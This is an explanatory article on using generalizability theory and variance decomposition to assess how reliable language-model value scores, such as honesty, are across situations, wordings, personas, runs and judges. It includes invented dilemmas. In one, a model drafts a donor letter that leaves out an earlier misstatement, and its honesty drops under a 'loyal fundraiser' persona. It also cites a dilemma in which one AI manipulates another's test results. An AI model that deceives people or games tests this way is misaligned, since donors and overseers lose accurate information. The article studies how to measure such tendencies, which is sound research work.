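# Variance decomposition and generalizability theory for AI value measurements

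## Value scores for language models and the conditions that change them

A value score is a number that summarizes how strongly a language model's answers or choices favor a value, such as honesty or security. Researchers use these scores to compare models and to look for warning signs before a model goes into use. The score depends on the model, but also on the situations the researchers picked, the wording, the language, chance, and whoever graded the answers. Variance decomposition splits the spread in a set of scores into parts with separate causes. In generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, researchers use these parts to work out how large a test must be for its results to hold beyond its particular questions.

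Psychologists call an abstract attribute that a test tries to measure a construct. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, uses the term only for systematic patterns in a model's responses and makes no claim about an inner state. "Value" has the same limited meaning here, so a model values honesty if its outputs lean toward honesty across many situations. Whether such stable leanings exist is largely an empirical question.

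### Three kinds of value test

Many researchers start from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Shalom Schwartz's refined theory of basic values arranges 19 values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. His revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave this questionnaire to six models. One item describes a person who thinks it is important to take care of those close to them, and the model answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A value's score is the average of its three items minus the model's average over the whole questionnaire.

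That subtraction, which value researchers call centering, can change which model scores higher on a value, because the centered score measures the value's priority relative to the model's other values. Suppose one model averages 5.3 on the caring items and 4.8 overall, while another averages 4.0 and 3.1. The first model has the higher raw score for caring, but the second has the higher centered score (0.9 against 0.5).

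The Moral Foundations Questionnaire works similarly for five areas of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. One of its items is "It can never be right to kill a human being." In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave it to 17 models and averaged the numbers of the answers the models chose. They presented each item separately to limit the effect of one answer on the next, whereas Rozen and colleagues put all 57 items of their questionnaire in a single prompt. Even two straightforward uses of a questionnaire can therefore differ in a condition that might affect the result.

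A second kind of test has models choose between options instead of describing themselves. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, assembled 3,000 dilemmas for AI systems. In one, the model learns that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, used 224 shorter scenarios, each with two defensible options, to place models on two cultural dimensions, sacred versus secular values and obedient versus emancipative values. A model's score on each dimension is the share of its choices that fall on one designated side. A model that took that side in 70 of the 112 scenarios for a dimension would score 0.625.

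The third kind of score comes from pairwise choices. Researchers record which of two things a model prefers, for many pairs, and fit a number to each thing so that differences between the numbers predict the choices. When the things are possible states of the world, the fitted numbers are utilities, as in the work of Mazeika and colleagues. Chiu and colleagues applied a related method to their dilemmas. They labeled each action with the values that support it and counted every choice as a win for those values over the values supporting the other action. From the wins they computed Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On the chess scale, a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. An Elo rating for truthfulness depends on which values it was compared with, and it ranks truthfulness against other values within one model, so it does not directly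 show which of two models is more truthful.

These methods can disagree about the same model. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, both models ranked privacy 14th of 16, yet privacy came first for both in the dilemmas. *STONIC* (2026), a framework for profiling model values, treats questionnaire results as inferences about priorities and calls for evidence of reliability before combining different kinds of test. This caution seems warranted because, according to Didenko and colleagues, the *STONIC* comparison of questionnaire answers with free-text responses to situations gave a median rank correlation of about 0.04, which is almost no relation.

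### One dilemma under changing conditions

Suppose a model works as an assistant at a small charity. Last year's newsletter said the charity had helped 400 families, but its records show 310. The director asks the model for a letter to a major donor that repeats the 400 figure. The model drafts a letter that gives the correct figure but doesn't mention the earlier mistake. A judge, which is a model or person that grades the answer, rates the draft's honesty at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100.

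Now change one condition at a time and leave everything else as it was. The scenario and all the numbers are invented.

| Condition | What is different | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 70 |
| Wording | A paraphrase with the same facts | 64 |
| Framing | The director asks what she should write herself | 85 |
| Language | A Spanish translation | 58 |
| Persona | An instruction to answer as a loyal fundraiser | 35 |
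| Run | The original prompt, sampled again | 76 |
| Judge | The original answer, graded by someone who treats silence about the mistake as concealment | 50 |

The scores range from 35 to 85 without any change to the model. Generalizability theory calls each of these conditions a facet, meaning a feature of the measurement that can vary. The situation is a facet too. If the researchers had asked about a job reference for an unreliable friend instead, the same model might have scored 40.

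Some of this movement may not be error. A paraphrase should keep the meaning the same, so a six-point change there looks like error. The change of framing is harder to classify, because giving advice and writing the letter are different acts, and a model could reasonably treat them differently. Someone choosing a model to write donor letters may care only about how it scores when writing the letter.

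It also matters whether other models' scores change by the same amount. Suppose a second model scores 60 on the original dilemma. If the stricter judge takes 20 points off both models, the first still leads by ten. But if the second model also scores 60 in Spanish, where the first drops to 58, their order reverses. Didenko and colleagues mostly found changes that preserved the order in their two cultural dimensions. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models remained broadly stable across topics, decision roles, languages and sampling temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). This supports ranking models on those dimensions. Honesty scores may behave differently, and a stable ranking is little help in judging whether a model clears a fixed threshold.

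### Reliability and validity

Reliability, which is whether a test would give the same result again, is easy to confuse with validity, which is whether the test measures the value at all.

Jung and colleagues examined both the reliability and the validity of the scores. To test reliability, they rephrased the items, reversed the order of the answer options, or ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, and counted how many answers stayed the same. Because rephrasing can also shift people's answers, they tested 150 human participants for comparison. The models were acceptably consistent under small changes, but much less so when the answer options appeared in reverse order. To test validity, they checked whether related tests gave related scores, and whether scores matched what the models did in ordinary tasks, such as giving advice on a moral dilemma. Scores on related tests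 were related in the expected way, but they did not match the models' behavior in the tasks.

A model that agrees with every statement on a test will get a repeatable score that reveals very little about the trait being tested. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed both with a statement such as "I am extraverted" and with its opposite. They measured this tendency as the difference between average scores on the two kinds of item, after reversing the scale for the opposites. On a five-point scale, a respondent that strongly agrees with everything gets a difference of 4, and people average close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. These are old models and the test was one of personality, but the same problem could arise wherever a score depends on agreement.

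A score that changes with every small alteration cannot be a good measure of a lasting tendency, so test developers should gather evidence of reliability early. For tests of values, they often haven't. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen instruments for eliciting values or cultural orientation from models and found that only three came with statistics on the stability of their measurements.

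### From one error term to several

The standard account of reliability for most of the twentieth century was classical test theory, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman's work in 1904. It treats an observed score as the sum of two parts,

observed score = true score + error.

A respondent's true score is the average they would get over endless independent repetitions of the test. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. If the honesty scores of a group of models have a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.8, 80 of that variance comes from lasting differences between the models and 20 from error.

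The theory does not separate the 20 into its sources, which a researcher needs to know to improve the test. More runs of each dilemma will reduce error that comes from chance in sampling. If the error comes from the choice of dilemmas, more runs will not reduce it, and the researcher has to write new dilemmas.

What counts as error also depends on how researchers estimate it. Suppose a model reacts unusually to the charity dilemma. A researcher who gives the same dilemmas twice and correlates the results will see that reaction both times and count it as part of the true score, while one who uses new dilemmas the second time will count it as error. The two will report different reliabilities for what looks like the same test, even though both did the arithmetic correctly.

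Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, trace the theory to dissatisfaction with this single error term. In their example, a person takes a test in one of several forms, on one of several occasions, with one of several testers. Each choice can affect the score, and generalizability theory estimates a separate variance for each.

The psychologists Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) published the first article on the theory. They redefined reliability as how well one can generalize from a single observation to a universe of observations, meaning all those that the user of the score would accept as equally good. With Harinder Nanda, they gave the full account in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Most researchers date the theory from that book (Brennan and Liao, 2020, *Generalizability Theory References*), although the work behind it was done mainly in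 the 1960s and one could look for its origins as far back as the 1920s.

The 1972 book replaces the true score with the universe score, the average over all acceptable observations. The two differ because the same respondent can have several universe scores. Suppose the charity model would average 70 over every acceptable honesty test in English and 58 over every such test in Spanish. Its universe score is 70 for someone who will only use it in English, and 64 for someone who gives the two languages equal weight. Before calculating anything, a researcher has to decide which of these scores the test should estimate.

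### One respondent or a population of respondents

It is usually obvious who the respondent is in a study of people, but not in a study of a language model. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers vary somewhat, or whether its distribution of possible outputs is a population from which each answer is drawn. Researchers have treated language models both ways.

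Treating the model as one individual or as a population changes what counts as error. In the charity example, the fundraiser persona lowered the score from 70 to 35. If the model is one individual, and the score should describe it across personas, that 35-point drop is a source of error in any single measurement. If the model is a population, the fundraiser is another respondent, and the drop is a difference between respondents, which the test is meant to detect. The same applies to the difference between 70 and 76 on a repeated run.

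Whether a model counts as one individual or many also determines which statistics are available. Jung and colleagues treated each model as an individual, so they left out Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items of a test are related across respondents. Alpha needs a sample of individuals, and they saw no clear way to construct one from a model. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues found that without personas or some other device to vary the answers, the models' responses differed too little, even at higher temperatures, for a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that rise and fall together.

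Personas supply the missing variation, but how much they supply depends on which ones the researcher chooses. Rozen and colleagues ran each of their prompts 300 times per model and temperature setting. With a plain prompt, the answers did not resemble those of a human population. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, both the ranking of values and the correlations between them came close to human data. Persona prompts are useful for simulating groups of people, but they give weaker evidence about the model itself, since a different list of personas would produce a different spread, and high reliability across 300 personas shows only that the test distinguishes between the personas.

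Some evidence supports treating a model as an individual. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) covers nine models and seven psychological instruments, with five repetitions per model in both Chinese and English. The repeated profiles were similar enough to identify which model had produced them. However, the profiles also differed between the two languages, so a model's scores can depend on the testing conditions even when the model is recognizable.

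Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that there is no consensus on which view is right, and they argue that researchers should justify their choice instead of making it ad hoc. The purpose of the measurement seems the natural basis for that justification. Someone who wants to know which of several models is the most honest needs a score that belongs to the model. In generalizability theory, the model is then the object of measurement, and situations, wordings, runs and judges are facets.

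Anyone who relies on such a score needs to know whether the variation comes from the models, the conditions, or particular combinations of the two. They also need to know how many situations are enough for the result to hold with a new set of situations.

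## How generalizability theory divides a score into parts

A generalizability study, or G study, starts from a table of scores, for instance with a row for each model and a column for each situation. Researchers use standard analysis of variance to compare the row and column averages with the individual scores and estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. The meaning of the results depends on the study's design and on what would count as repeating the measurement.

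### Objects, facets and designs

Here the objects of measurement are models, and a model's universe score is its average score over all the conditions the researchers would accept. The charity dilemma, for example, is one condition of the situation facet.

Researchers choose those conditions. In an example from *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992), one investigator accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as essay raters, while another is interested in high school teachers. Neither choice is wrong, but readers have to know which one the investigator made.

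In a crossed design, every model answers every situation. If each model gets its own situations, the situations are nested within models, and a model can look honest because it happened to get easy ones.

One facet can also be nested within another. *Cross-cultural validation of the stroke riskometer using generalizability theory* treats questionnaire items as nested within countries, because people in different countries answered translated items. A researcher who tests values in English and Spanish must also decide whether to treat situations as nested within languages. If a Spanish dilemma counts as the same situation as its English original, language and situation are crossed, and the researcher can estimate how much particular dilemmas change in translation. If it counts as a new situation, that change can't be separated from the ordinary differences between dilemmas. Crossed data are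 more useful because a researcher can use them to estimate how a nested test would perform, but can't use nested data to estimate how a crossed test would perform.

A facet is random if its tested conditions represent a larger set and the researcher would accept others from that set in their place. It is fixed if the tested conditions are the only ones of interest. A study can have both kinds. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of essay grading by language models, treats the writing tasks and the raters as random and the two types of task as fixed.

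Strictly, a random facet requires random sampling from an infinite universe. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, calls this a useful idealization that is seldom if ever literally true. It is probably even less true of dilemmas written to test language models, because nobody has a list of all acceptable dilemmas to draw from. A result generalizes to situations like those in the test, and readers have to judge which situations are similar enough.

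### The model for one facet

In this invented example, three models (A, B and C) each respond once to the same four situations, and a judge rates the honesty of each response from 0 to 10.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Model C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

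Generalizability theory treats each score as a sum of four parts:

score = grand mean + model effect + situation effect + residual.

The grand mean is the average score over all models and all situations. The model effect is the model's universe score minus the grand mean, so it is positive for a model that is more honest than average. The situation effect is the average score of all models in that situation minus the grand mean, so it is positive for a situation in which models are more honest than average. The residual is what remains of the score after subtracting the grand mean and both effects.

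With the averages from the table standing in for the unknown true ones, model A's score in situation 3 divides into

7 = 5 + 1 + 0 + 1.

Model A scores one point above average overall, and situation 3 is of average difficulty, so we would expect A to score one point above the overall average there. It scored two points above, which leaves a residual of one point. The other residuals are calculated the same way.

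| Residuals | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Model B | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Model C | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The parts always add up to the score, because the residual is defined as what the other parts leave over. The division therefore doesn't depend on scores following a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The effects are also uncorrelated with one another, mostly as a consequence of how they are defined and of random sampling. Their variances therefore add:

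variance of single scores = σ²(model) + σ²(situation) + σ²(residual).

These three terms are the variance components. They describe the spread of single scores (one model's score in one situation), not of averages over a whole test.

### A G study by hand

To estimate the components, a researcher first calculates three mean squares, which measure the spread of the row averages, the column averages and the residuals.

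The model means of 6, 5 and 4 differ from the grand mean by 1, 0 and −1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. Each mean is the average of four scores, so the sum of squares for models is 4 × 2 = 8. Only two of the three differences are independent, which gives two degrees of freedom and a mean square of 8 / 2 = 4.

The situation means of 4, 6, 5 and 5 differ from the grand mean by −1, 1, 0 and 0. The squares of these differences also add up to 2, and each mean averages three scores, so the sum of squares is 3 × 2 = 6. Dividing by the three degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 2.

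The squared residuals add up to 8. There are (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom, so the mean square is 1.333.

The mean square for models is not yet an estimate of how much the models differ. Model means would vary somewhat even if all models had the same universe score, because the residuals don't average out completely over four situations. The researcher removes this contribution by subtracting the residual mean square:

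σ²(model) = (4 − 1.333) / 4 = 0.667

σ²(situation) = (2 − 1.333) / 3 = 0.222

σ²(residual) = 1.333.

The total variance in single scores is 2.222. Lasting differences between the models make up 30% of it, differences between the situations 10%, and the residual 60%. Twelve scores are far too few for stable estimates. Studies with missing answers or many facets need other methods, but the logic is the same.

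### Where the formulas come from

The subtraction relies on expected mean squares, which are the average values the mean squares would take if researchers repeated the study many times with new models and situations. Let n(m) be the number of models and n(s) the number of situations.

A model's mean over the test is the sum of the grand mean, its model effect, the average of the situation effects, and the average of its own residuals. All models face the same situations, so the average situation effect is the same for each of them and adds nothing to the spread of their means. Two sources of spread are left. The model effects contribute σ²(model), and the average of n(s) uncorrelated residuals contributes σ²(residual) / n(s). The mean square is n(s) times the variance of the model means, so

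expected mean square for models = n(s) × σ²(model) + σ²(residual).

The argument for situations is the same with the roles exchanged, since every situation mean covers the same models:

expected mean square for situations = n(m) × σ²(situation) + σ²(residual).

The residuals take one more step, because the researcher calculates them from sample averages. Subtracting a row's average removes a share 1 / n(s) of the residual variance, and subtracting a column's average removes a share 1 / n(m) of what is left. In the example the twelve squared residuals should therefore add up to 12 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 6 times σ²(residual). Dividing by 6 instead of 12 corrects for the loss:

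expected mean square for residuals = σ²(residual).

The researcher then replaces the expected mean squares with the observed ones and solves the three equations to get the components above. If the models had differed very little, their mean square could have fallen below 1.333 by chance, which would have made their estimated component negative. Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero.

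### Relative and absolute error

Whether the test is good enough depends on the use someone makes of it, because two kinds of error are possible.

Absolute error is the difference between a model's average on the test and its universe score. It matters when someone wants to know how honest a model is, or whether it meets a fixed standard. If the four situations happen to be easy, every model's average is too high, so differences between situations count toward absolute error.

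Relative error is the error in a model's position compared with the other models. Easy situations raise all the averages equally and leave the positions alone, so only the residuals count. Averaging over n(s) situations divides each variance by n(s):

relative error variance = σ²(residual) / n(s) = 1.333 / 4 = 0.333

absolute error variance = [σ²(situation) + σ²(residual)] / n(s) = 1.556 / 4 = 0.389.

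Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which is the share of universe-score variance in the total of universe-score variance and error:

generalizability coefficient = 0.667 / (0.667 + 0.333) = 0.667

dependability coefficient = 0.667 / (0.667 + 0.389) = 0.632.

With one situation instead of four, the generalizability coefficient is 0.667 / (0.667 + 1.333) = 0.333 and the dependability coefficient is 0.300.

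The generalizability coefficient is approximately the correlation we would expect between the models' scores on this test and their scores on another test with four new situations. In a design like this one, its estimate equals Cronbach's alpha. Jung and colleagues saw no clear way to calculate alpha for a single model, but the calculation is straightforward when several models are the respondents.

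Writers use these names differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies this theory to AI models, first defines the generalizability coefficient with the variance between items in the denominator, which Brennan would call dependability. It later gives the usual formula, with relative error only. For a single situation in the example, the first definition gives 0.300 and the second gives 0.333. The difference is small here but can be very large when situations differ a lot, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

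The coefficients also depend on which models are in the comparison. Suppose model A had scored two points higher in every situation. The residuals and both error variances would be the same, so the test would be no more precise, but the model component would rise from 0.667 to 4 and the generalizability coefficient from 0.667 to 0.923. A researcher can get a high coefficient by including one very dishonest model, or a low one by comparing models that are nearly alike.

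Brennan (2003) therefore recommends reporting error variances alongside the coefficients. The square root of the relative error variance is 0.58 points on the honesty scale. The difference between two models includes the errors of both, so its standard error is √(2 × 0.333) = 0.82 points. Model A leads model B by one point, only slightly more than one standard error, so the four situations give weak evidence that A is more honest.

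When scores are compared with a fixed standard, their distance from it also matters. Brennan describes a version of the dependability coefficient that adds the squared distance between the overall average and the cutoff to both the numerator and the denominator. If a model must score 8 to pass and the average is 5, this coefficient is about 0.96, because all three models fall so far short that a different set of situations would rarely change whether they pass. With a cutoff of 5, it falls back to 0.632. A test can therefore be adequate for deciding whether models meet a standard but still be poor at measuring how honest they are.

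### When differences between situations matter

The situation component can be very large without changing how the models rank. Suppose situation 2 had been so easy that all three models scored 10 instead of 6. The model means would be 7, 6 and 5, with the same order and gaps as before. The situation component would rise from 0.222 to 6.889 and the dependability coefficient would fall from 0.632 to 0.245, but the generalizability coefficient would stay at 0.667.

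*Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) gives a similar example with invented times for soldiers who load, unjam and unload a revolver. The component for tasks is 20.0, larger than the 14.1 for soldiers, because some tasks take longer than others. The soldier-by-task component is zero, so the soldiers who are fast at one task are fast at the others. As far as this source of error goes, one task would rank them as well as three.

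An interaction between model and situation, by contrast, changes how models score relative to one another. In the honesty example, A beats B by three points in situation 1, ties with it in situation 2, and loses by one point in situation 4. Someone who used only situations 2 and 4 would rank B first, with an average of 6 against 5.5 for A. Adding situations helps because reactions peculiar to one situation partly cancel out in the average.

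The interaction includes any change in the gap between models across situations, even if their order stays the same. For example, A leads B by three points in situation 1 and by two in situation 3. A large interaction component therefore does not prove that the models' rankings change, so a researcher has to check the scores as well.

An average effect near zero is no reason to ignore a facet, because the facet can still change the order of models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that manage how a model works through a task. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. But on identical questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one scaffold lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised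 that of Llama 4 by 18.8. These are safety scores, so they don't establish how large such interactions between model and facet are for values.

Crossing also keeps easy and hard situations from affecting the ranking. If each model had answered a different set of four situations, some models would have had an easier test, and the situation component would have affected their order. Relative error would then equal absolute error, and both coefficients would be 0.632.

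### Interaction and chance in a single run

The residual reflects chance as well as the way a model reacts to a particular situation. Model A scored one point more than expected in situation 3, perhaps because it is unusually honest in situations of that kind, or perhaps because sampling happened to produce a good answer. With only one run, we can't tell these explanations apart.

Whether extra runs would help depends on whether the residual is interaction or chance. If the whole residual of 1.333 is interaction, running each of the four situations ten times would leave the generalizability coefficient at 0.667, because A would react to situation 3 the same way every time. If the whole residual is chance, ten runs of each situation would reduce the relative error variance to 1.333 / 40 = 0.033 and raise the coefficient to 0.952. A researcher with only one run per situation can't tell which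 case applies.

Repeated runs separate the two because answers from the same model to the same situation can differ only by chance. The general derivation in *Supplemental Text Material*, a set of notes to a statistics textbook, allows for any number of runs. With n(r) runs for each combination of model and situation, and σ²(chance) as the variance between them,

expected mean square within combinations = σ²(chance)

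expected mean square for the interaction = n(r) × σ²(model × situation) + σ²(chance).

The first line gives the chance component, and subtracting it from the second gives the interaction. If n(r) is 1, there is no spread within a combination to measure, so only the second line remains. The two components can't be separated because that line is one equation with two unknowns.

When a model must choose between an honest option and a dishonest one, chance can affect its answer considerably. If it picks the honest option with probability p, the variance between runs is p × (1 − p). The variance is 0.25 if the model chooses honestly half the time and 0.09 if it does so 90% of the time. Single answers are therefore noisiest when a model chooses each of two values about equally often.

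This problem is easy to overlook because a study may contain many repeated grades without any repeated answers. *Generalizability Theory* (Verhelst, 2004), a supplement to a Council of Europe manual on language examinations, discusses reading tests from the PISA school survey. The pupil-by-item component made up between 50% and 61% of the variance in five countries. Four raters had graded the answers, but each pupil had answered each item only once, so this component mixes pupils' particular strengths with chance variation in their answers that day. More raters would not have separated the two, because they would all have graded the same answers. The same applies when five judges grade one answer from a language model.

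### Adding framing as a second facet

Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, extended the theory to observations that vary in two ways at once. Suppose researchers now put every dilemma to every model in several framings, such as asking it to write the donor letter or to advise the director on what she should write. Each score divides into eight parts:

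score = grand mean + model + situation + framing + (model × situation) + (model × framing) + (situation × framing) + residual.

The term for each pair is the pair's average minus the grand mean and the effects of its two members. The model × framing effect, for example, is the model's average in that framing, minus the model's overall average, minus the framing's overall average, plus the grand mean. Every part except the grand mean has a variance component. The last two columns of the table follow Brennan's (2003) rules for sorting the components, with situations treated as random throughout.

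| Component | What a large value would mean | Framing random | Framing fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models are more honest on average | Universe score | Universe score |
| Situation | Some dilemmas get more honest answers from all models | Absolute error | Absolute error |
| Framing | One framing raises or lowers all models' scores | Absolute error | No contribution |
| Model × situation | Gaps between models depend on the dilemma | Both errors | Both errors |
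| Model × framing | Gaps between models depend on the framing | Both errors | Universe score |
| Situation × framing | A framing matters more in some dilemmas, for all models alike | Absolute error | Absolute error |
| Residual | One model reacts unusually to one dilemma in one framing, or chance affects the answer | Both errors | Both errors |

For a test that averages over n(s) situations and n(f) framings, both random, the relative error variance is

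σ²(model × situation) / n(s) + σ²(model × framing) / n(f) + σ²(residual) / [n(s) × n(f)].

Adding situations does not change the middle term. If models respond very differently to framings, a test with a thousand dilemmas in a single framing will still rank them unreliably across framings.

Shavelson and Webb describe a study with the same structure, in which two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety. The variance component for survivors, which reflects real differences between them, was 1.84. The component for interviewers was 0.49, but the survivor-by-interviewer component was 1.82, almost as large as the one for survivors. Each interviewer seems to have drawn out different information from different people. The generalizability coefficient was 0.33 for one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 for two of each. The way researchers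 present a dilemma to a model might have a similar effect, though this study isn't evidence that it does.

The number of components grows quickly as facets are added. Two facets give seven components, three give 15, and four give 31, as in Shavelson's example with soldiers. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, scored 300 people across three facets (two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods). Even with 14,400 scores, the study had only one for each combination, so the interaction between people and all three facets could not be separated from chance.

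### Persona and framing as error, condition or subject

The table shows that the model-by-framing component from the same data can count as error or as part of the universe score, depending on the claim. In an example from Brennan (1992), students write on three essay prompts and two raters grade each essay. If the prompts are random, the universe-score variance is 0.25 and the relative error variance is 0.09, which gives a coefficient of 0.74. If the prompts are fixed, the student-by-prompt variance of 0.05 moves from error to universe score. The universe-score variance rises to 0.30, the relative error variance falls to 0.04, and the coefficient rises to 0.88.

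The second coefficient is higher because it supports a narrower conclusion, about how well students write on these three prompts, and not because the test has improved. An investigator who fixes the prompts can't say how students would do on different ones. At least one facet must be random for the analysis to make sense, because if every facet is fixed, there is nothing to generalize to and all error is zero by definition.

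The same choice comes up with personas. Suppose the second of the two models in the charity example scores 55 for honesty when it plays a loyal fundraiser.

| | No persona | Loyal fundraiser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70 | 35 | 52.5 |
| Second model | 60 | 55 | 57.5 |

A company that will use a model without a persona should fix that condition and ignore the fundraiser scores, in which case the first model is more honest. A company that will use both conditions equally should fix both, and then the second model has the higher universe score. The first model's large drop as a fundraiser is part of its universe score here, because the same drop will occur in use.

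A regulator might want to know how honest the models are under whatever personas customers will assign. The two conditions are then a sample from a large set, so persona is a random facet, and differences in how the models react to the personas count as error. Two personas would be a very small sample, so the regulator should have little confidence in either ranking. The personas tested would also have to resemble the ones customers use.

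To decide whether a facet is random or fixed, a researcher can imagine repeating the whole measurement. The facet is random if the repetition could reasonably use new personas or framings, and fixed if it would have to use the same ones. Wording is almost always random, because one good paraphrase would do as well as another. Framing is less clear, because a researcher could reasonably swap one neutral introduction for another but may well want to keep writing the donor letter and advising on it as two fixed conditions.

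When a fixed facet has only a few conditions, researchers can analyze each one separately, since averaging over them can hide the most useful information. Brennan (2003) does this with a study in which 40 people had their blood pressure taken three times in each of three places. For systolic pressure, a single reading had a dependability of 0.84 in the laboratory but only 0.38 at home. Similarly, one run could be enough to score a model's values without a persona but far too few when the same model is in character. Multivariate generalizability theory, a more elaborate version of the theory, gives each model a separate universe score for each fixed condition and estimates how those scores are related.

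A researcher may also want to study the effect of persona itself, such as how much the fundraiser persona lowers honesty. The score of interest is then the drop in honesty, which is 35 points for the first model and 5 for the second, and the researcher is measuring the model-by-persona interaction. Variation in the drop across situations is error, so the researcher needs enough situations to estimate the average drop well. The drops may not be dependable even if the original honesty scores are highly dependable.

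Any facet can serve as the object of measurement, so a study can also swap the roles of the model and the condition. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) is a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend. Its formula for the generalizability coefficient puts the variance between prompts in the numerator and treats models and repeated runs as sources of error. The variance components it reports, however, come from a simpler analysis that treats each model-prompt pair as one unit. A study of personas could likewise make the persona the object of measurement, to test whether some personas reliably produce more honest answers than others, whichever model plays them. A high coefficient would then mean that the study distinguishes personas reliably, but it would not show which model is the most honest.

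A condition's effect is hardest to notice when a study never varies the condition and nobody mentions the choice. Verhelst gives the example of a pupil who always takes tests in a noisy school. The noise lowers every score by a similar amount, so it becomes part of the pupil's measured ability instead of appearing as error. A fixed instruction at the start of every prompt works the same way for a language model. Its effects become part of the model's universe score, and the researcher can detect them only by varying the instruction, not by adding situations or runs.

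## Calculating how many situations a conclusion needs

A G study estimates variance components for single answers, but researchers report averages over a whole test. They use a decision study, or D study, to calculate from those components how dependable a test of any given size is expected to be. This needs no new data, so a researcher can compare dozens of designs before writing any more dilemmas.

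### From single answers to a planned test

Take an invented honesty test scored from 0 to 100, on which models average 70. The design is crossed, and both facets are random.

The researcher chooses how many situations and framings the planned test will have, and these numbers can differ from those in the G study. Each component that involves situations but not framings is divided by the number of situations, each that involves framings but not situations by the number of framings, and each that involves both by the product of the two numbers. The model component stays at 4 whatever the design.

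| Component | One answer | 10 situations, 1 framing | 38 situations, 5 framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Situation | 20 | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Framing | 2 | 2.0 | 0.400 |
| Model × situation | 12 | 1.2 | 0.316 |
| Model × framing | 3 | 3.0 | 0.600 |
| Situation × framing | 4 | 0.4 | 0.021 |
| Residual | 15 | 1.5 | 0.079 |
| Relative error variance | 30 | 5.7 | 0.995 |
| Absolute error variance | 56 | 10.1 | 1.942 |

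The relative error variance is the residual variance plus the variances of the two interactions that involve the model. With one situation in one framing, the generalizability coefficient is 4 / (4 + 30) = 0.12, so a single dilemma ranks the models only a little better than chance. Ten situations in one framing raise the coefficient to 4 / (4 + 5.7) = 0.41.

### The ceiling set by a single framing

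The model-by-framing component makes up more than half of the relative error in the ten-situation test, compared with a tenth in a single answer. Because the test still uses only one framing, this component stays at 3 however many situations are added, and the coefficient cannot exceed 4 / (4 + 3) = 0.57.

| Situations | 1 framing | 3 framings | 5 framings | 10 framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
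| 10 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 38 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

A coefficient of 0.80 takes 38 situations with five framings, or 20 with ten. With three framings it is out of reach, since the coefficient approaches 0.80 as situations are added but never gets there. For any target G, the number of framings has to exceed

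σ²(model × framing) × G / [σ²(model) × (1 − G)],

which is 3 × 0.8 / (4 × 0.2) = 3 here. It is worth doing this calculation before planning the number of situations.

Any facet that the test doesn't average over sets a similar ceiling. Didenko and colleagues cite a model fitted by Žatuchin in which going from one run to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, because nearly all of the error came from sources that repeated runs don't reduce. Messing (2026) applies D studies to language model scores in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and likewise notes that adding items does not reduce error from the choice of prompt and judge.

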